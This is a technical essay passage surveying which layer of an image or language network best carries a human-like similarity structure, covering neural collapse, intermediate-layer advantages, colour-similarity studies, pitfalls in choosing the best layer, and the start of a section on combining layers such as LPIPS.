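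Most of the variation between networks came from individual pictures rather than category averages. Two networks might place frogs and trucks the same average distance apart but differ in which frogs lie nearest to each other. Dropout reduced the differences between networks but did not remove them. The better the networks performed on their task, the less similar their tables were, so training increased the differences.

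According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, agreement between such networks is high in the early and middle layers and falls with depth. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, agreement at the third layer was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to that in the earliest layers.

Late layers agree less across training runs than early layers do, but this doesn't rule out a quality space in a late layer. Rosenthal expects no two people to discriminate exactly alike, and two training runs could likewise produce two quality spaces. A late-layer similarity table from one network is therefore evidence only about that network, and supporting a claim about what the task or the architecture produces requires several training runs. Early layers may agree better only because they are still close to the pixels, which are the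 same for every network.

### Neural collapse

The kinship among categories in ResNet152 is not a stable end point for every classifier. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a pattern that they called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four parts, all of which concern the pre-output layer and the weights that follow it:

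1. The states for all inputs of one class shrink towards their average.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
3. The weights that compute a class's score line up with that class's average.
4. The network's choice comes to match a simple rule, which assigns an input to the class with the nearest average.

The arrangement in the second part is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With K classes, the cosine between any two centred averages is

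cosine = −1 / (K − 1)

so three classes form an equilateral triangle, and for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 every pair has a cosine of about −0.11. A cat is then exactly as far from a dog as from a truck.

A fully collapsed layer would keep only the network's labels. Its distance table would contain two values, zero for pictures of the same class and one fixed distance for all other pairs. A winner-take-all read-out arranges colours in the same way. If this layer were the network's quality space, the network would have ten qualities, all equally different from one another. Rank correlation could not be used to compare the ten class averages with human judgements, because it needs some pairs to be closer than others.

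Full collapse requires that the classes be about equally common, the labels be free of error, and the number of classes be no greater than the number of units plus one. Training must also keep reducing the loss, its measure of error, towards zero. ResNet152 had evidently not fully collapsed, since more than a quarter of a picture's neighbours still had a different label.

### Similarity that appears early in training and fades

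If training pushes the last layer towards equal distances between classes, it is puzzling that networks ever learn which classes are alike. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this puzzle using small transformers and artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs consisted of an identifying number, a shade such as "dark red", and a kind of shape such as "small circle". The model had to output one of eight labels, here "red circle".

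One study used representational similarity analysis to compare the last layer's similarity table with two reference tables. In the first, the similarity of two inputs was the number of attributes they shared, so a red circle and a red square scored 1, and a red circle and a blue square scored 0. The second gave 1 to inputs with the same label and 0 to all others, as neural collapse predicts. After 30 passes through the data, the models' tables resembled the first reference, with correlations close to 1 for some models. By 10,000 passes, they had become more like the second. Both stages were clearest in the larger models.

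Zhao and colleagues trace the early stage to the words that inputs share. Their simplified model adds up one learned vector for each word in the input and rescales the sum to a fixed length. They prove that the first training step changes the states for each label by an amount roughly proportional to

W (I + m BᵀB)

where W holds the output weights, I is the identity matrix, m is the number of examples per label and each entry of BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. Every red circle in the training data adjusts the vectors for shades of red, and those vectors also appear in red squares, so the two groups move together. If training finds the best possible solution, however, each state points exactly along the weights for its own label, and the similarity between red circles and red squares is gone.

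Label-driven similarity was generally strongest in the layers closest to the output. In the language of colours and shapes, groups based on shared attributes could remain in earlier and intermediate layers after disappearing from the last layer. This did not happen in every case, and in two more complex languages, which imitated grammar, the upper layers often had both kinds of structure.

Ten thousand passes is also far more than usual, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Language models usually read most of their training text only once or a few times, so they may never get near the second stage.

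### What survives in the last layers of language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and the class of a state is the token that comes next. In "Once upon a time," the state at "time" belongs to the class of the comma. Neural collapse in a language model would therefore bring together the states of all contexts that continue with the same token, which would not be direct evidence of whether "time" resembles "hour".

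Language models don't meet most of the conditions for collapse. At most 4,097 points can be equally distant from one another in the state space of Llama-3.1-8B, but its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same context can have different continuations. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, to find out how close they come to collapse despite this.

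In larger models that had trained for longer, contexts with the same next token drew closer together, and the averages for each next token spread more evenly over a sphere. But the cosines between these averages became more uneven, which Wu and Papyan take to mean that similarity became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. They say these pairwise similarities often show which words are related or interchangeable. The last layer of these models therefore still has a similarity structure, but it is based on the next token.

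*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise argues that the last-layer states of such models encode latent concepts. Zhao and colleagues explain how this can happen when contexts have several possible continuations. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" can continue with "beaches" or "restaurants", and another context that shares some of these continuations will have a similar last-layer state.

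The average cosine between class averages is a common sign of collapse, but it can't establish that collapse has happened. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that if K centred vectors all have the same length, their average cosine is −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged. Take four class averages at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of −1 and four have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3, the value for a perfect collapse with four classes. Yet the classes are not equally similar, since some of these points are 1.41 apart and others 2. Only the spread of the cosines shows whether the differences in similarity have disappeared, and Wu and Papyan measured that spread. Abrahao withdraws earlier claims based on the average, including Abrahao's own.

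Abrahao then measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Near the output, the variance of the states, meaning their average squared distance from the overall mean, splits exactly into three parts:

total = variation among contexts with the same next token + variation among tokens within a category + variation among categories

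The categories were ten groups of tokens that a clustering algorithm formed from the class averages.

| Model | Contexts with the same next token | Tokens within a category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69% | 4% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85% | 8% | 7% |

Apart from GPT-2 XL, whose category averages nearly all point the same way, context accounted for 79 to 91 per cent of the variation. Abrahao argues that the model needs this variation to store information, so it is not a sign of unfinished collapse that more training would remove. Suppose the next token must be a colour word, and the context determines whether it is "red" or "green". If all such contexts had the same state, the final matrix would give them the same probabilities, and the model could not use what it had read to choose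 between the two words. For categories with two tokens, Abrahao proves that the variation must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which of the two comes next.

The general version of this result is still a conjecture. The variation among token averages within a category rose with an estimate of that information for every trained model and way of forming categories that Abrahao tested, but the total variation did not. This fits the storage account more closely than a simple count of leftover noise would.

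In Pythia, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 5 and 7 per cent by the middle of training. It then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Pythia, which was trained on ordinary text, therefore did not show the one-way loss seen in the artificial languages.

Near the output, distances in a table of 5,000 nouns may depend heavily on the text around each noun. The last layers of language models still have a similarity structure, but in a table from a single setting, a difference in context could look like a difference between words. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore had reason to repeat their measurements in several settings.

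### The advantage of an intermediate layer

Many applications, such as grouping news stories by topic, need one list of numbers to represent a whole text, and developers usually take it from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the best choice. They took the states of every layer in Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides; LLM2Vec, a set of Llama 3 models retrained to look both ways; and Mamba, which processes text without attention. They scored each layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which involve classifying texts, sorting them into clusters or ranking them by relevance.

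In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues think intermediate layers have discarded superficial detail but not yet specialised in predicting the next token.

To measure how much a layer discards, they use a quantity called matrix-based entropy. It starts from a table of dot products between the states of all tokens in a prompt, the same kind of table as a similarity structure. In its most common form,

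S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table, which measure how much the states vary along each independent direction. If ten tokens have states that all point the same way, S is 0. If their states are equally long and all at right angles, S is log 10, or about 2.3. A low value means that the layer has compressed the prompt's tokens into a few directions.

In Pythia, S dropped sharply in the middle layers, and it dropped further in larger models. When Skean and colleagues fed Pythia prompts with many repeated tokens, the middle layers became even more compressed, as expected if they discard redundancy. Random tokens raised S mainly in the first few layers. The middle layers also changed most during training, while the early layers settled quickly.

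Skean and colleagues found the same pattern in one image model, AIM, which predicts the next patch of a picture from the earlier ones. Four other image transformers did best in their last layers. The researchers conclude that predicting a sequence in order, whether of words or patches, causes the compression.

BERT is hard to fit into this explanation. It does not predict text in order and shows little compression in its middle layers, yet one of its intermediate layers also beat its last. Perhaps specialisation in the training task matters more than compression. That would also explain why the last layer does best in ViT, an image model trained on labelled pictures, since the test there was to name the object. But the last layer also did best in BEiT, another of the four, which learns to fill in hidden patches much as BERT does with hidden words. The advantage of an intermediate layer is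 well supported for language models, but its cause is less clear.

### Phases across the depth of a language model

Several findings suggest that language models process text in a rough sequence of phases. Skean and colleagues cite a hypothesis that the early layers convert raw tokens into a basic form the rest of the network can use, which is consistent with how early those layers settle in Pythia. The last layers shift towards predicting the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines the layers in between more closely.

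They wanted to find the concepts a model is in a position to put into words, even if it never does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a token's state at layer ℓ would affect the final states of that token and all later ones. Averaged over a thousand prompts, these effects form a matrix J(ℓ), and for a hidden state h the lens gives

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

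The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates the state's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one text.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens ranked words about thoughts and consciousness highly, along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

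They describe three stretches of layers:

- In roughly the first third of the model, the rankings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable.
- In a band after that, the top words name abstract concepts that need not match either the input or the next token.
- In the final few layers, the top words switch to the token that the model is about to produce.

Gurnee and colleagues take the term "workspace" from Dehaene's global workspace theory. Dehaene also places the finding in "a band of intermediate layers" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary he wrote with Lionel Naccache.

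Some of the pattern follows from the lens itself. At the last layer, a token's state is its own final state and no longer affects later tokens, so J can only rescale it and the lens reproduces the model's own prediction. The switch therefore had to happen somewhere, but the lens does not determine where, or guarantee that the preceding layers would hold unspoken concepts.

The stronger evidence for a middle band comes from how the rest of the model uses it. For each word, the lens yields a direction in the residual stream. In the middle band, the next layer's feed-forward network amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In the early layers it amplified them no more than random ones, and in the final layers the amplification weakened again. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the one per cent of attention heads in the band that best copied these directions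 from one token to another. In one test, switching off these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept inserted into its states from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's first choice of next token at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for random heads.

Paßler and Doerig require a candidate structure to shape later processing, so by their standard this is better evidence for the middle layers than a high benchmark score. However, it concerns the directions for single concepts, not the distances between them. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to similarity. They gave the model lists of 80 words and recorded which words ranked highly at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far ranked highly at a time. When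 the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list ranked highly after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. When colour words followed, the animals soon dropped out. Related concepts therefore tend to be active together in the middle band, as they would be in a smooth code, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether more closely related concepts overlap more.

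The same results also make "the middle layer" an imprecise answer. The directions for words account for only part of a hidden state, and most of its features lie outside them. A cosine between two whole states at 50 per cent depth therefore mixes concepts that the model can report with much that it can't. If only the reportable part matters, the candidate for the quality space is a set of directions spread over a band of layers, and a similarity table computed from one layer's complete states would not measure it.

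### What usefulness can show about a quality space

A high score on the embedding tasks shows that a layer's states contain information that a simple program can use. Tasks that cluster texts or rank them by closeness also test distances directly, so a high score on those tasks shows that the layer's distances are not just noise. If an intermediate layer places two complaints about a bank closer together than a complaint and a recipe, its similarity structure follows at least some differences in meaning.

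People chose the benchmark tasks and their correct answers, so a layer that sorted texts by length or style could have a perfectly consistent ordering and still do badly on every task. The early layers of ResNet152 group light pictures together and dark pictures together, which is a similarity structure even though it is useless for naming objects. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a similarity structure, and a high score shows that the layer's ordering fits the purposes of the people who wrote the benchmark.

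Some tasks do not even depend on the order of the distances. A text classifier can learn weights for the numbers in a state, so two layers can score equally well even if they differ in which texts are most alike. The same is true of the encoding models used in brain studies.

A layer's distances can also be useful to a researcher even if the network doesn't use them. A researcher who clusters texts by their states at layer 16 adds their own read-out, and the model, like the honeybees, may never use the distances this read-out relies on. Skean and colleagues did not test whether it does, and did not need to for practical applications. Changing the distances at one layer and rerunning the later layers would be a closer test.

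Ranking layers or networks by success at the trained task avoids the problem of outside standards, but it could favour those in which similarities between classes have become most nearly equal. Neural collapse makes the pre-output layer better suited to its task, in that the distances to the class averages are enough to choose a label. Wu and Papyan found that language models with more evenly spread class averages also predicted new text better, even among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

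## Which layers match human similarity judgements

Benchmark tasks test a layer's similarities only indirectly. A more direct test is whether things that people find alike also have similar hidden states at that layer. Colour is the best-studied case because distances in CIE-LAB already approximate how different colours look to people.

### Colour descriptions in language models

Loyola and colleagues gave six language models, with 26 to 42 layers, descriptions of colours whose CIE-LAB coordinates were known. Five of the models were trained only on text, and the sixth, PaliGemma2, was also trained on images. One set of descriptions has 8,521 mostly plain entries in ten languages from a colour-naming study. Another has 21,364 inventive names in six languages that users submitted to a website. They also used 122 chips from the Munsell system, a collection of colour samples meant to look evenly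 spaced.

For each layer, they compared the table of distances between descriptions with the table of CIE-LAB distances between colours. They used a version of CKA that first turns every distance d into a similarity,

similarity = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

where σ is the median distance in the table. A pair at the median distance gets 0.61, and a pair twice as far apart gets 0.14, so differences among very distant pairs hardly count. As a check, they put the CIE-LAB coordinates in place of the hidden states and got a high score. Shuffled data scored almost zero.

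For the English descriptions and the inventive names, the match was best somewhere between layers 0 and 6 and then fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer. The Munsell chips scored higher, and their match held up better towards the output. Part of this advantage came from the size of the set, because CKA scores for 122 items and for several thousand are not directly comparable. Loyola and colleagues therefore drew 122 English descriptions at random, five times over. The last-layer score of Llama-3.1-8B, which had been 0.07 with up to 1,000 descriptions, was now 0.14. The gap between the two sets shrank, but the scores still peaked early and then fell in every model:

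| Model | Highest score | Layer of the highest score (average of five samples) | Score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

In three of these five models the best match came at layer 0, the starting state before any layer has processed the text, although Loyola and colleagues describe the best layers as early to intermediate. In these models a token's starting state depends only on which token it is. If "dark" and "green" are each one token, the average starting state for "dark green" is therefore halfway between their vectors.

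Loyola and colleagues found much higher scores for English descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those that do not, such as "dull teal". In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score was 0.36 for the 2,916 descriptions with a basic term and 0.09 for the 1,761 without one. The other models showed a similar gap. Loyola and colleagues conclude that human-like colour structure appears mainly when language uses the standard colour categories.

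Shared words could explain at least part of the match. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their starting states are similar, and the colours are similar too. The score could therefore be high even if the vector for "red" were no closer to the vector for "orange" than to the vector for "blue". Comparing only descriptions with no words in common would show whether the match depends on shared words.

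Loyola and colleagues suggest that the match with human judgements falls towards the output because predicting the next word does not require the model to keep colours in order. They also found that the match was better in layers whose states vary along many directions, and worse in late layers, where a few directions account for most of the variation. Work on neural collapse in language models suggests that states near the output may also depend more on which words are likely to follow a description than on the colour it names.

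### Networks that take in images

An older study of image networks found the best match much later in the network. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained networks to recognise the surface colour of an object under changing light, an ability called colour constancy that people also have. Each picture was a computer rendering of an object floating in a room under one of 279 natural lights. The object's surface had one of 1,600 Munsell colours, and the network had to identify which one.

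Flachot and colleagues' main network, DeepCC, has three convolutional layers, which combine values from small areas of the picture. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and a final layer gives the scores. For each layer, they used multidimensional scaling to turn the distances between colours into a three-dimensional map. They then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit the colours' positions in CIE-LAB and calculated how much of the variation in those positions the fitted map explained.

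The fit was best at the first fully connected layer, where the map explained 88 per cent of the variation in CIE-LAB and 91 per cent in the Munsell system. By chance, it would rarely explain more than about 10 per cent. The hues formed an almost perfect circle, and a third dimension ordered them by lightness. The network was not trained to produce this structure, since training counted a near miss and a wildly wrong colour as equal errors.

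Flachot and colleagues call this the penultimate layer, but another fully connected layer, the pre-output layer, lies between it and the scores. The fit was worse in the pre-output layer. They attribute the drop to the need to produce separate categories, which also leads to neural collapse. The pre-output layer could not have collapsed fully, because its 250 units allow at most 251 equally distant classes.

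The training task may explain why colour persists deeper into DeepCC than into a language model, since DeepCC has to tell 1,600 colours apart at its output. But the task can't be the whole explanation. Flachot and colleagues trained four other architectures on the same pictures, and the map explained no more than 53 per cent of the variation in CIE-LAB in any of their layers. These networks were better at the task than DeepCC, so a network can name colours accurately without arranging them as people do. The comparison with language models is also confounded, because the language models received words instead of light and the two studies used different scores.

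Representing colour is less useful to a network trained to recognise objects. Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, asked 100 people which of two pairs of coloured tiles contained the more similar colours. They then measured how often the pair that was closer together in a network's late layers was also the pair most people chose. Over 200 comparisons, a ResNet trained to classify objects matched the majority 56.5 per cent of the time and a vision transformer 46.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A network trained to copy the style of paintings reached 66 per cent, and a wavelet algorithm, which applies fixed filters to the picture without any training, reached 71 per cent.

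These figures understate how often the ResNet agrees with people about ordinary pairs of colours. Nadler and colleagues chose 140 of their 200 pairs because the ResNet and the wavelet algorithm disagreed about them. In the comparisons that included at least one pair on which the two agreed, the ResNet matched the majority 71 per cent of the time. In the same survey, distances in a standard colour space designed to match human vision predicted only 73 per cent of the majority's choices, so a colour space is an imperfect substitute for asking people.

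Nadler and colleagues also tested the ResNet's layers without the survey answers. They sorted 1,000 striped pictures into clusters according to a layer's states and measured the share of pictures whose colours fell within the range of only one cluster. The share was 0 for the first stage of the network, 0.12 for the third, 0.21 for the fifth and 0.22 for the pre-output layer. Later layers did better, the reverse of the trend in the language models. Random clusters scored 0.11 and the wavelet algorithm, a fixed filter, scored 0.81. The pre-output layer is a poor candidate for a human-like colour space because it scored only 0.01 above the fifth stage and far below the wavelet algorithm.

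A newer study, *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026), compares how colour representations change across the full depth of eleven vision transformers. The test colours were 330 Munsell chips, shown as flat patches and as shaded spheres. The human standard was a model of colour names fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. This model has 86 overlapping categories, so a very dark red can belong partly to a red category and partly to black. Two colours count as similar if they belong to the same categories to similar degrees.

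At the final output, two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, matched the human standard best. Their rank correlation for the spheres was about 0.67, and no other network exceeded 0.58. After Igali and Shamoi removed the part that ordinary colour distance could explain, the masked autoencoders' correlation was still about 0.46, while the highest among the other networks was 0.28.

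The masked autoencoders were the only networks whose alignment with human similarity judgements did not fall towards the output. In networks trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, alignment started high at the input and declined steadily. It also declined in the DINOv2 networks, which, like the masked autoencoders, are trained without labels or text. Of the two networks trained to sort pictures into classes, the larger dropped sharply in its middle layers and stayed low, while the smaller partly recovered.

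Rebuilding the pixels of a hidden patch requires knowing its colour, which could explain why masked autoencoders keep colours in order. Igali and Shamoi offer this only as an interpretation, because the eleven networks also differ in size, training data and other respects. The stimuli may also have helped the masked autoencoders, since a chip with a single colour favours a network that registers colour over the whole picture. In photographs, masked autoencoders were best at encoding the background's colour, while networks trained with text were best at encoding the main object's colour.

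The high scores at the input also make the early layers' results harder to interpret. The pixel values of a red patch are closer to those of an orange patch than to those of a blue one, so an early layer may match human judgements simply because it has not changed its input much. Similarly, the starting states of language models may match because the descriptions share words.

Igali and Shamoi also describe an earlier comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who tested sixteen networks against people's judgements of colour similarity. They used RSA and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, which tries to match the points of two similarity structures using only the distances within each. Their results suggested that CLIP came closest to the fine detail of human judgements, but in Igali and Shamoi's own evaluation CLIP was well behind the masked autoencoders. Igali and Shamoi used graded colour names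 as their human standard instead of similarity judgements, so which network is the most human-like may depend on the standard.

### Ratings and response times for objects

For photographs of objects, the layers that best match people's ratings differ from those that best match their response times. Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, compared every convolutional and fully connected layer of 26 image networks with five sets of human data. Three were ratings of how similar two photographs look, how similar the things named by two words look, and how typical a picture is of its label. The other two were response times. In the discrimination task, people saw two pictures in quick succession and decided whether they were identical, which takes longer when the pictures are alike. In the priming task, people decided whether a picture was real or scrambled,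 which is quicker after a similar picture.

| Human data | Network with the best layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of photographs | GoogLeNet | 0.77 |
| Similarity of named things | GoogLeNet (same layer) | 0.67 |
| Typicality of a picture | DarkNet-53 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination times | EfficientNet | 0.23 |
| Priming times | ResNet-50 | −0.13 |

The priming correlation is negative because more similar pictures produce faster responses.

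Günther and colleagues also ranked all the layers on each set and averaged the ranks. The seventh layer of VGG-M-1024, just before the output layer, had the best average rank over the three sets of ratings, but its average rank over the two sets of response times was 260. The sixth layer of VGG-M, a closely related network, had the best average rank on response times, but its average rank on ratings was 157.

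These ranks exaggerate the difference between the two layers. The layer that best matched the ratings had a correlation of 0.741 with the similarity of photographs, and the other layer had 0.714. For discrimination times, their correlations were 0.199 and 0.222. Hundreds of layers have similar correlations, so a small change in correlation moves a layer many places in the ranking.

The distinction between the two kinds of data still matters for quality-space theory, because Clark uses evidence like ratings, while Rosenthal uses evidence closer to the discrimination task. If the two kinds of evidence did favour different layers, the choice of layer would depend on which version of the theory is right. The discrimination times are only a rough guide, because they come from photographs that people can easily tell apart and so don't measure just noticeable differences.

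Many researchers avoid the question by using the last layer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people understand the features of six vision transformers, but examined only the last internal representation of each. This layer served different functions in different networks. It was the pre-output layer in networks trained with labels and the output of the image encoder in CLIP.

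Testing only one layer of a network can miss information in the others. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, compared networks with people's similarity ratings for 360 pictures of rocks. They used the pre-output layer of ResNet-50 and a CLIP network's final representation of the image. Both reflected how light, coarse-grained and shiny the rocks looked to people, but the correlation with people's ratings of red versus green hue was 0.009 for ResNet-50 and 0.09 for the CLIP network. An earlier layer might have kept the hue, since alignment with human colour categories declined with depth in most of Igali and Shamoi's networks, but the study tested only one layer of each of these two networks. Vision-language models that gave similarity ratings in words had hue correlations between 0.32 and 0.75, but those ratings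 come from the whole model, not one layer.

### Picking the best of many layers

Even when all layers are compared with the same human judgements, one can look like the best match by luck. Suppose all 32 layers of a model match the judgements equally well, with a true score of 0.30, and the choice of stimuli adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each layer's measured score. If the errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 0.40 on average. With 400 layers, it would be about 0.45. In real networks, neighbouring layers have similar states and therefore similar errors, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

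Günther and colleagues ranked at least 383 layers. The top layer had a correlation of 0.231 with discrimination times, and the layer in 137th place had 0.199. With 3,000 pairs, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.02 if the pairs are independent. Some of that error cancels out when two layers are tested on the same pictures and people, but a gap of 0.03 among several hundred candidates is still weak evidence for any one layer.

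Günther and colleagues also scored each network by its best layer on the same data. This favours networks with more layers, because there are more to choose from. But this bias can't explain their main result, that networks that classify more accurately do not match people better, because the networks that did best on ratings and response times have only eight layers.

The same problem arises with correlations. Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the states of different layers to sort colours in several ways, for example into warm and cool. In Llama-3.1-8B, they report a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy on warm and cool colours and the match to CIE-LAB. They computed 120 correlations for various models, tasks and scores, of which 15 (12.5 per cent) were statistically significant. At the usual threshold, about six would be significant by chance. Classifier accuracy and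 the match to CIE-LAB are probably related, but the correlation of 0.70 is too favourable to be a representative example.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer with one set of stimuli and score it with another:

1. Divide the stimuli into two groups. Dividing the pairs is not enough, because the same colour would then appear in pairs on both sides.
2. Compute the match for every layer on the first group and pick the best layer.
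3. Report that layer's score on the second group only.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and record how often each layer wins.

With 122 chips, this leaves 1,830 pairs in each half and excludes the 3,721 pairs that combine a chip from each half. But the second group's score is not biased by the selection, and the fourth step shows whether the data support one layer or only a region of the network.

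Loyola and colleagues' five random samples illustrate the fourth step. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, layer 0 was best in every sample. In Gemma-2-9B, the best layer varied, with a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 4.2. A researcher who used only one sample for Gemma-2-9B would have reported one layer, and another sample could have given a different one.

Researchers also need to use the first group to make their other choices, such as which tokens to use. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token of each description instead of the average over all its tokens, the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B moved from layer 0 to layer 3, and the highest score in Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.20 to 0.03. A researcher who tries several ways of reading each layer and reports the best combination is choosing from many more candidates than there are layers.

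Resampling the stimuli also gives a better estimate of a score's uncertainty. Igali and Shamoi computed their confidence intervals by resampling the 330 chips instead of the 54,285 pairs of chips. Pairs that share a chip are not independent, so treating them as if they were would make the intervals too narrow.

### From a match with people to a quality space

Tests on held-out stimuli can show that one layer matches human similarity judgements better than the others. Concluding that this layer holds the network's quality space also requires assuming that the space resembles the human one.

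A network might group colours as a person with red–green colour blindness does. Its input has three numbers for each pixel, so its early layers still separate red from green, but its later layers merge the two colours and its output ignores the difference. If a researcher compares the layers with the similarity judgements of people with typical colour vision, an early layer will probably match best because it still separates red from green. The comparison would then favour a layer because of a difference that is not part of the network's quality space.

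A poor match is just as hard to interpret. Nadler and colleagues found that none of the ResNet's layers grouped striped pictures well by human colour distances. The ResNet may have no orderly colour space, or one that differs from ours. Rosenthal expects even two people's spaces to differ, and a person's space is likely to differ far more from an image classifier's.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the human quality space is the only one anyone has been able to check. Researchers can compare people's reports of how colours look with a map of the colours people can tell apart. No one can make the same check for a network, so without a human standard almost any layer's table could pass for a quality space. Networks also learn from pictures people took and sentences people wrote, so some resemblance to human similarity judgements is a reasonable first guess.

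This reply is a good reason to test methods on people. If a procedure for choosing a stage of processing picks the wrong area in a human brain, nobody should trust it with a network. But the human case supports using the procedure, not expecting the same result in other systems. Mantis shrimp, for example, seem to code colours quite differently from people.

The guess that networks resemble people is also much better supported for some properties than for others. All the networks Sanders and colleagues tested reflected the lightness of rocks, but two of them barely reflected the difference between red and green. A researcher who assumes that people and networks share a space would have to say in advance which properties it covers, and then show that the network itself treats stimuli as similar when they are alike in those properties.

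## Combining several layers into one similarity measure

The layer whose distances best match people's similarity judgements varies with the network, the stimuli and the kind of judgement. A researcher can instead add up the distances from several layers and treat the total as the network's measure of similarity. The total depends on how much weight each layer gets, so the researcher has to choose a way to set the weights rather than a single layer.

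### Adding up distances

For two inputs x and y, the usual formula is

D²(x, y) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · ‖h_x(ℓ) − h_y(ℓ)‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen layers and each weight w_ℓ is zero or positive. Someone who multiplies each layer's states by the square root of its weight and joins them into one long list gets the same distances. A combination is therefore a similarity structure in its own right, and if all weights but one are zero, it is the structure of a single layer.

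Giving every layer a weight of 1 does not make the layers count equally. In an invented example, layer A gives inputs *a* and *c* the state (1, 0) and input *b* the state (0, 1). Layer B gives *a* and *b* the state (100, 0) and *c* the state (96, 28). The squared distance between *a* and *b* is 2 in layer A and 0 in layer B, and the squared distance between *a* and *c* is 0 in layer A and 800 in layer B. Summed over both layers, *a* is closer to *b*. If every state is first divided by its length, the squared distance between *a* and *c* in layer B falls to 0.08 and the other three stay the same, so *a* is closer to *c*.

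| Pair | Layer A | Layer B | Sum | Layer B, scaled | Sum, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *a* and *c* | 0 | 800 | 800 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without scaling, *a* is closer to *b*, because layer B's numbers are a hundred times larger and determine the order, but with scaling, *a* is closer to *c*. Dividing each layer's squared distances by the largest one in that layer instead would give both pairs a total of 1.

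Rescaling similarity tables before adding them can improve the combined measure. In *High-Level Perceptual Similarity is Enabled by Learning Diverse Tasks*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2019) tried to match 6,016 pairs of pictures that people had posted online as lookalikes. They added similarity tables from different networks, which involves the same arithmetic as adding tables from different layers. The best sum of raw tables ranked the right partner first for 627 pictures. When they first gave every table the same mean and spread, the best sum did so for 785.

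Scaling leaves another imbalance in a transformer. Each layer's state is a running sum, so adding up the states of layers 1 to 32 counts a difference between two starting states 32 times and a difference added by layer 32 only once. One way to correct this is to weight what each layer adds instead of the running sums. *DySem* (2026) reports that, across ten language models, the sum of all the attention additions measured text similarity better than the complete final state in 61 of 70 comparisons. That sum gives attention's additions a weight of 1 and the starting state and feed-forward additions a weight of 0, a choice based on the benchmark results.

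### LPIPS

The best-known combination is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* to predict which pictures look alike to people. They built it on image classifiers that others had already trained. The AlexNet version uses the five convolutional layers and leaves out everything after them, including the pre-output layer. It compares two pictures in four steps:

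1. Run the network on both pictures and record the five layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one for each channel (a feature that the layer detects).
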